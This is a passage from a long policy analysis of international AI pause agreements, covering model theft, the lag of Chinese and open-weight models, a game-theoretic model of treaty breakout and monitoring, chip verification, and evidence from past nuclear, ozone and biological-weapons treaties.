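Using the same jump rate with and without an agreement probably understates the agreement's benefit. AI Futures Project argues that even American regulation alone would slow China down, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. An international agreement would slow every country outside it in the same way. Someone who stole the leader's model during a pause could get the one at which the leader stopped, but in the same month of a race they might get a much more dangerous one.

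If the lack of new models halved the jump rate, from once in five years to once in ten, the risk after a 36-month pause would be 12% to 22% instead of 21% to 37%. Halving is only a guess. Thieves may try just as hard to steal a two-year-old model if it is still the best in the world, and they would have longer to do it.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on what companies do with the time. If they develop at full speed while their security is poor, other countries may steal very capable models. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI becomes superhuman. This benefit would be small if companies treated security as less urgent once the race had stopped.

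Some agreements would also spread capability faster. Plan A would make all AI research public, which would make it easier for the parties to check each other's work and give companies less reason to pursue better capabilities. But anyone with hidden chips could read the same research. The AI Futures Project considers publication more acceptable under an international deal than by the United States alone, and says the choice depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. Plan A therefore has opposing effects on sudden jumps, since it would leave fewer dangerous models to steal but publish more of the methods for building them.

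### Have past gaps closed smoothly or in steps?

According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so Gan's constant six-month lag is a reasonable average for a gap that has varied a lot.

China looks much closer to the United States on test scores than it does when the gap is measured in months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Months are more useful for assessing a pause, because a small difference in scores can still take a long time to close.

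Most measurements of open-weight models also show a lag of a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compares major open-weight models with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score. When their weights were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. These lags show no steady trend. The best Chinese open models are now about three months ahead of the best American ones.

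A lag measured this way falls suddenly with each major release and then grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The sudden falls don't prove that capability spread suddenly, since the developer may have been catching up gradually for months before the release.

Averages avoid some of this problem, but they differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up slightly from three months for 2023 to October 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

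The true gap may be larger than either estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real gap could be greater still. A larger gap gives a paused leader more time before others catch up through ordinary diffusion, but also makes a successful theft more valuable.

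DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest candidate for a sudden jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was 9.8 months behind proprietary models when it came out in December 2024, the widest gap in its data. About a month later, R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's somewhat different scale. If the two scales are comparable, the lag more than halved within weeks. R1 also helped other followers, because its weights were public. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* describes how Chinese companies rushed to use R1 in their products and then released many open models of their own.

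Kimi K3 caused similar excitement in July 2026, but it looks more like ordinary progress. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses that it was about six months behind the best closed models and notes that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. thezvi also warns that the months are "denser" than they used to be. When AI improves faster, a six-month lag is a larger gap in capability, and closing it would take a larger jump.

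Followers seem to have advanced fairly smoothly over several years, with occasional steps equal to a few months of progress. None of the measured steps took an open-weight or Chinese model past the American frontier on the broad indexes. But these comparisons cover only models that companies chose to release, so they don't measure how often a government might steal a private one, which is the rate that matters most for the illustration.

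Past steps have also been temporary. According to Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the average gap in test scores between closed and open models was 8.04 points in January 2024. It fell to 0.5 points by August and almost to zero after R1, then widened to 3.3 as closed reasoning models pulled ahead again. In a pause, the leader couldn't pull ahead again, so a step as large as R1's would permanently remove more than half of the gap. In the simple formula, the follower would then catch up in less than eight months instead of 12.

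## Would the parties keep the agreement, and how much does cheating take away?

A follower can also catch up by cheating. Gan's estimate of a 2.3% risk after a three-year mutual pause assumes that neither country secretly resumes development while the other keeps its promise. In a game that Gan built to examine this assumption, two self-interested governments have good reason to comply for about 19 months. Plan A predicts that a secret project would probably fail, but gives about a 50% chance that the deal itself dissolves or badly degrades before 2040.

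### Why a country might sign and then cheat

In the game, each country either pauses or advances. The table shows what a country gets in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what the country then has, minus its costs. Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

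- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 difference, and lower spending accounts for the other 0.6. But each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing brings 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it brings 1.0 instead of 0.6. Without monitoring, both therefore advance.

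Inspectors can change this. In the game they find a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. They have to find it within the response window, w, which is the time before the cheater overtakes the country that is still pausing. If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of a race. The chance that they don't is e^(−mw), so complying pays at least as well as cheating when:

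3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), which is 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter a breakout. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m in Gan's example, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. That limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if:

w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

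If the window is shorter than this, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In this example it is, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait. Even with a believable threat, both governments will still choose to advance if each expects the other to cheat.

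### Why time runs against the agreement

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the window is comfortably long. Both countries' capabilities then stay frozen while their stocks of chips keep growing, so a breakout that begins later has more computing power and makes the same progress faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperation, after paying for enough monitoring |
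|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed since the first day. A fixed standard for inspectors also becomes inadequate, because finding a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start but too late if the breakout begins in month 12.

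Gan varied the assumptions to see how far the date moves.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
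| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Halving the cost of monitoring is almost enough for the whole 36-month pause, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research cuts the risk after a full pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. A similar proportional cut in the game makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Inspectors who already check the pause could probably check the safety work too at little extra cost.

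A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months even if it started six months behind. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. This is a problem for Plan A, which would take China from about a tenth of America's computing power to more than half by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

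The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The game also covers a single round of decisions, whereas governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating. Finally, the game treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory, but the leader in the underlying model still finishes first, so a follower that cares only about finishing first would gain nothing from a breakout.

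The game's risks are also milder than the model's. Fear of AI makes a government want an agreement, but past a certain point it also makes the government worse at enforcing one. If a race carries the model's 80% risk, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the threat is credible from the first day, but governments have so little to gain that they stop wanting to pay for monitoring almost immediately.

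### Deterrence is not prevention

Surprisingly weak monitoring is enough to make compliance worthwhile. At the start of the pause, the required rate is one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would discover only 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% would succeed. This is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that tried anyway, because it wanted control more badly or misjudged its chances, would probably succeed.

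If both countries funded as much monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring.

In the game, monitoring reduces risk only by deterring cheating, because catching a cheater doesn't restore the agreement. After a cheater is caught, the other country restarts, both countries race, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 20% to 40%. An attempted breakout at the threshold therefore carries an average risk of 26%, compared with 10% if both comply.

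Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, sets much the same goal for a real agreement. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that an agreement should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. That may well be the best anyone can do, but Gan's numbers show how much danger it could leave.

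### What could a secret project achieve?

In Gan's game, the follower breaks out using its whole national programme. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to trace. *Introducing Plan A* estimates these at 1.5% of the existing stock and calculates that a project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimates of a year and a decade differ mostly because they assume different amounts of computing power and define success differently. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, a follower with 1.5% of its chips would do research at about 12% of its usual speed. Its catch-up time in the simple formula would be about 26 months instead of 12, and catching up with a paused leader would still leave it far short of a decisive advantage. If every new chip went to an inspected site, the hidden stock wouldn't grow, which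 would remove the main reason the window shrinks. Control over new chips may therefore do more to preserve an agreement than frequent inspections. But it wouldn't help much if a government expelled the inspectors and took over its own declared data centres.

In the comments on thezvi's post, a member of the Plan A team estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The scenario itself puts the chance of success at less than 10% and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile. These figures come from the team's own model and assume that the American government does its part competently.

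The plan's supplement, as quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power for a Chinese diversion effort that begins a year before the deal. If China has 8% of the world total at that point, as in Forethought's account of the plan, the upper figure is about 17% of China's own supply. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 18 months instead of 26. The team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

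One reason to doubt the tracing figure is that existing controls have been evaded. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) found clear evidence that companies in China's military industry had obtained far more computing power after a breach of American export controls. Under an agreement, both governments would share control of the chip supply. That ought to work better than controls that one imposes on the other, but a government that planned to cheat would only pretend to cooperate.

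Another objection is that better algorithms could make a small stock of chips dangerous. The same reader noted that the team's median estimate for a secret project, 1.5 million H100 equivalents, is comparable to the computing power of over a million human brains. The team replied that this figure doesn't yet allow for detection, and that Plan A deliberately expands legal computing power because algorithms leak to secret projects and computing power doesn't. It also thinks sudden breakthroughs that work far below the frontier's scale have been rare. That argument is reasonable for a few years but weaker for the decade the plan has to last.

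A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog questions the conclusion that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, and argues that China might sign to slow America down while also running a secret project. China would then gain from the slowdown even if the project failed. This is a good objection to the claim about motives, and it suggests an attempt is more likely. It doesn't directly change the 10%, which is about whether a project would succeed.

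Tom Davidson of Forethought is more worried about what happens after inspectors find something. Plan A relies on each side building its data centres where the other could destroy them. By the 2030s there would be so much computing power that a cheater might get through the takeoff period in weeks or even days, so a delay of a few days in responding could be too long. A government that punishes cheating would also expect to lose its own data centres in return, which would wreck much of its economy, whereas Gan's leader only has to restart its programme. Davidson suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would make the threat more believable but would mean trusting AI with an act of war.

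The team's own odds make open failure about five times as likely as the secret cheating discussed so far. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders and relative power change. Another critic of the AI Futures Project complains that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. One of the plan's authors replied that the team debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed it. A 50% chance of failure already seems a fairly large allowance for these criticisms.

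### What inspectors can check now

Outsiders can already watch large data centres from space. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis. The images contradicted some of the companies' announcements, so they are a useful independent check on construction. They show much less about what the chips inside are computing.

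Baker, Kulp and Marks describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that states would need safeguards against abuse of the system.

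Engineers have started on those tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, in which a verifier recomputes some of the work to check what the rack did. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. The field is still small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop where about 40 people met to agree on what to build. Extending verification from one rack to every large data centre in two rival countries would be a big step.

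According to Plan A, the technology could be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours reports the plan's cost estimates, which are single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, cost won't stop governments from monitoring each other. The bigger problem may be that inspectors could learn secrets that their own government wants. Gan counts only resources and leaves this risk out. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks that research done now could reduce both the expense and the security worries.

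Some rules would remain hard to verify. Harack expects detailed limits on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to meet severe political resistance. Limits on large training runs are easier to verify because those runs need so much specialised hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret.

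Compliance would be far easier to check if outsiders could see everything that AI companies' researchers see. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined risks inside leading AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact the answers. But opening the research would require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The METR employee who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence expects a more limited system of third-party audits instead.

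Inspection might eventually stop being enough. A participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario asked what would happen once both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence without the other noticing. The agreement would then depend on each government being too afraid for its own safety to use the algorithm.

### What a breach does to the estimate

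The table uses the formula for an agreement that may fail to show how quickly cheating reduces the benefit of Gan's three-year pause, with a race risk of 80%. The middle column assumes that a breach returns the world to that race as if there had been no pause. The right-hand column assumes that the parties complete a year of safety research before the breach, which lowers the risk afterwards to 27%. The chances of breach are only illustrations.

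| Chance of breach | Average risk if the pause achieves nothing | Average risk if a year of research counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% | 10% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |

At a 50% chance of breach, the agreement still lowers the risk by 39 percentage points in the worse case and 65 in the better one, compared with almost 78 if there is no breach. A pause by the leader alone leaves a risk of 29%, so in the worse case the agreement loses its advantage over that pause once the chance of breach exceeds about a third. The better case is slightly too optimistic, because the 27% risk assumes that both countries restart openly, and a secret breakout would give the less careful country a head start.

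How an agreement ends can matter more than whether it lasts the full term. Suppose governments foresee Gan's month 18.9 and end the pause together then. Interpolating between the results for 12 and 24 months gives a risk of roughly 12%, about 10 percentage points more than after the full three years. Most of the benefit comes early, so a short agreement that both sides keep could easily do more good than a long one that one side breaks in the first few months.

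This discount shouldn't be applied to every published estimate. Lifland's 28% risk under Plan A covers good and bad attempts, so it presumably includes some chance of failure already. If it includes the team's 50% chance of failure, failed deals can carry an average risk of at most 56%, even if successful ones carry none. That is well below Lifland's 75% for a race. On these numbers, a deal that falls apart is still considerably better than no deal.

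### States that never sign

A country outside the agreement could undo a pause without cheating if it caught up with the leader, and how soon it could do that depends on its chips. Suppose such a country is two years behind the leader and has 1% of the leader's computing power. If its computing power keeps doubling every six months, Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing gives a catch-up time of about 37 months, slightly longer than a three-year pause. If the parties stop it from getting any more chips, the catch-up time rises to almost 11 years, with the other assumptions unchanged. Copying would shorten both times, particularly if the parties published their research as Plan A requires.

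*Introducing Plan A* treats most countries as unlikely to be a problem. It describes offering them data centres on their territory, access to the permitted AI and a share of the wealth it creates, in return for following the rules. No country besides the United States and China can do much with advanced AI at present, so the other countries' agreement isn't strictly necessary. The plan evidently assumes this will change, since according to 80,000 Hours the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

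MIRI's researchers rely more on fear to keep governments from racing. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would race if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. It adds that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death might still take the gamble, and the major powers would then have to make clear that they would stop the project, by force if necessary. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

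Threatening force would avoid one weakness in Gan's game. A coalition that stops an outsider's project doesn't have to join a race it considers suicidal, so its threat can be credible even when the coalition thinks the risk is very high. But this works only if several major powers share MIRI's view of the danger. Governments that put the risk at 5% would be reluctant to start a war over it and might be tempted to build the technology themselves.

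A refusal by China or America would matter most. Two critics whom thezvi discusses doubt that China would ever accept a deal that kept it behind, and one adds that America would insist on staying ahead. If both claims are right, there may be no terms that the two countries could sign. thezvi replies that many deals looked impossible for this reason until the pressure became great enough. If either country stays out, the agreement would be close to a pause by the other alone.

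## What did earlier treaties change?

Researchers have tried to measure how much treaties that restrict dangerous or profitable activities changed what governments did. The estimates range from no effect to a fall of more than 80% in the yearly chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons. All of these estimates are difficult to make because governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already meant to do.

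### Why good compliance proves little

By the early 1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties, even with little threat of punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of these scholars, attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, weak administration, or social and economic changes that a government can't control. If that is right, it is encouraging for an AI agreement, because the United States and China could hardly punish each other without hurting themselves.

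Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly complied with treaties but argued that this showed little, because governments avoid negotiating treaties that they expect to break. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts no more mistakes at their concerts than in a district that cut nothing and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

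Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms treaties are shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, SALT I, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II required fewer launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, roughly as both sides had planned. Both governments could comply while changing very little. The START treaty of 1991 was deeper, since it cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards and nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty.

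Deeper treaties also need more enforcement. In a model that Downs and colleagues use, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same proportion. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. A 5% cut needs two periods of retaliation, a 37% cut needs retaliation that never ends, and no threat of retaliation through tariffs can sustain a larger cut. A halt to frontier AI would require the leading countries to give up nearly everything they would otherwise do in the field, so by this logic it needs far stronger enforcement than most existing treaties have.

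The argument holds only if states are tempted to cheat. Where everyone gains by following the same rule, as with rules of the road, even a demanding treaty needs little enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that they can't measure temptation directly, so they point to trade, where the rules became stricter over the decades and enforcement grew with them. Members authorised retaliation only once under the old trade agreement, but its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises it automatically unless every member objects. For AI, the temptation looks real, given how much Trump values the American lead.

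A treaty can restrain an arms race even when compliance is poor. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington and London. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Yet Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that the treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Governments spent less on large warships for over a decade, although they kept arming in other ways. A limit on training compute could have the same mixed result if companies put the money into better algorithms.

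### The average treaty

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties do. According to the lead author's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 24,096 records in a ten-year project and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They pooled the 82 better studies statistically and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended.

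Some treaties may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. But a treaty can look harmful without causing harm if the countries with the worst problems are the most eager to sign.

The average effect is a poor forecast for an AI agreement. It includes human rights treaties, which mostly concern how a government treats its own people, so other governments gain little by enforcing them. A pooled result near zero can also combine treaties that worked with others that backfired.

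The finding about enforcement is more useful. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman tell policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a later commentary on sharing vaccines, cites the study's discouraging result but still favours a treaty if it is enforced.

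Trade treaties differ from other treaties in more than enforcement, though. A country can raise tariffs on one violator without raising them on its other partners, but if it answers a breach of an AI agreement by resuming its own development, it raises the risk for everybody, including itself.

### Nuclear weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has left and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so this record leaves out three of the countries that most wanted the bomb.

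Statistical studies disagree about how much the treaty reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 of them, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The effect is hard to measure because countries joined for different reasons. Some had no interest in nuclear weapons and wanted the civilian technology that came with membership. Others wanted weapons but joined under pressure from allies, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions held them back. The treaty made a large difference to the second group and none to the first, but the two are hard to tell apart because every member has a reason to present itself as uninterested in weapons.

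Scholars haven't agreed on how to classify states' reasons for joining nuclear treaties. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, finds five rival explanations: national security, outside pressure, global norms, benefits available only to members, and domestic politics.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016. They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. In the matched sample, the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, which is 83% lower.

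An invented example shows what it would take to explain this result away. Suppose that the treaty does nothing at all. A country with a secret interest in nuclear weapons has a 10% chance of pursuing them each year, and any other country has a 0.5% chance. If 65% of the non-members and 7% of the members are secretly interested, the averages are:

- non-members: 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 0.5% = 6.7%
- members: 0.07 × 10% + 0.93 × 0.5% = 1.2%

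These are almost exactly the published figures. But to produce them, secret interest would have to be nine times as common among non-members even after Fuhrmann and Lupu matched the countries on everything they could measure. Their tests also suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Smaller differences would leave a real effect, but one below 83%.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may have no definite answer because countries did not join the treaty at random. The data are also limited because governments hide their nuclear programmes and few countries have built weapons. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful can change a study's conclusion.

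The NPT is an imperfect precedent for an AI agreement, even if the 83% figure is right. It mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the two leading countries, as the missile treaties did, and several of those treaties were shallow.

### Ozone and biological weapons

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty by linking models of ozone, climate, the carbon cycle and ultraviolet damage to plants. They estimate that plants and soils in that world could hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, which might add 0.5 to 1°C of warming. Lancaster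 University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total additional warming at 2.5°C.

UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* reports that these results assume CFC use would have kept growing by 3% a year. That is a 28-fold increase from 1987 to 2100. Governments would probably have acted long before then, as skin cancer spread and crops failed. The simulation is good evidence of what the chemicals could do, but its estimate of the treaty's effect includes reductions in CFC use that might have happened without the treaty.

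Economists who looked at the same treaty in 1994 came close to the opposite conclusion. Downs and colleagues cite Scott Barrett, who doubted that it had done much better than countries acting separately, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought it required only cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts made by then had come before ratification, but it was too early to judge the later phase-out in developing countries. The treaty's real effect must lie between these views, which differ almost entirely because of different beliefs about what would have happened without it. Estimates for an AI agreement have the same problem when they assume that the alternative is a full-speed race.

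The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a ban can achieve without inspection. It has prohibited countries from developing or possessing biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so the treaty changed little there. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other governments no right to inspect the site.

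The convention seems to have had almost no effect on the two superpowers' behaviour. It may have done more elsewhere. *Our WMD treaties are working* includes it among the agreements that have helped to curb the spread and use of such weapons, although some had more impact than others. An AI research ban that relied on good faith would probably do no more to stop a determined government than this convention did.

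### Why governments refuse inspectors

A state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why arms control is so rare. But inspectors who can see everything also learn how to attack the country they inspect.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, an agreement deters cheating only when:

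**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon, compared with being punished. S is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the other state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if the attempt is detected, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known.

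With invented values of 5 for S, 20 for G and 0.5 for k, the other side needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt if λ is 10%, and at least 62.5% if λ is 20%. But with enough access, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that level of access corresponds to a 50% chance of detection, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Rapid AI progress could rule out an agreement in the same way, which is another reason to negotiate early.

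Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons work. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not threatened his security, a deal would have been possible and the 2003 war would not have happened.

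Better technology sometimes solved the problem. Talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites let each side count the other's launchers. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them in its own factories. The negotiators settled on less intrusive inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The devices engineers are now testing on AI chips have much the same purpose.

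Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks win domestic arguments over arms control mostly because neither rival state will accept enough inspection to reassure them. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is at least common.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies use them. States failed to agree on limits for almost every widely used technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including drones and cyber weapons. The uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is specialised, so inspectors can examine it closely without seeing much else.

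AI in general seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. But a limit on all large training runs, civilian as well as military, would be easier to check because inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles between the wars. Spies could have checked that ban from outside, but the civilian economy would have lost the use of the vehicles. A limit on training would likewise forbid civilian training runs that people want.

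### How frontier AI compares

The three best-known cases differ in several ways that probably affected how well they worked.

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers? | Yes, a few large plants make the material | Yes, a limited number of chemical companies | No, ordinary laboratories are enough | Yes for chips, no for algorithms |
| Can outsiders check? | Mostly | Mostly | Hardly | Probably for large training runs, hardly for research |
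| Acceptable substitutes? | Partly: allies' protection and civilian nuclear power | Yes, other chemicals | Yes for nuclear powers, which have other weapons | Partly: existing models and specialised AI |
| Enforcement? | Sanctions and threats of force | Trade limits on non-members | Complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | Not yet decided |

A limit on chips is much like nuclear controls, while a limit on research looks more like the ban on biological weapons. The biggest difference from the ozone treaty is that nothing would fully replace the more capable AI that a halt forbids, whereas companies could replace CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

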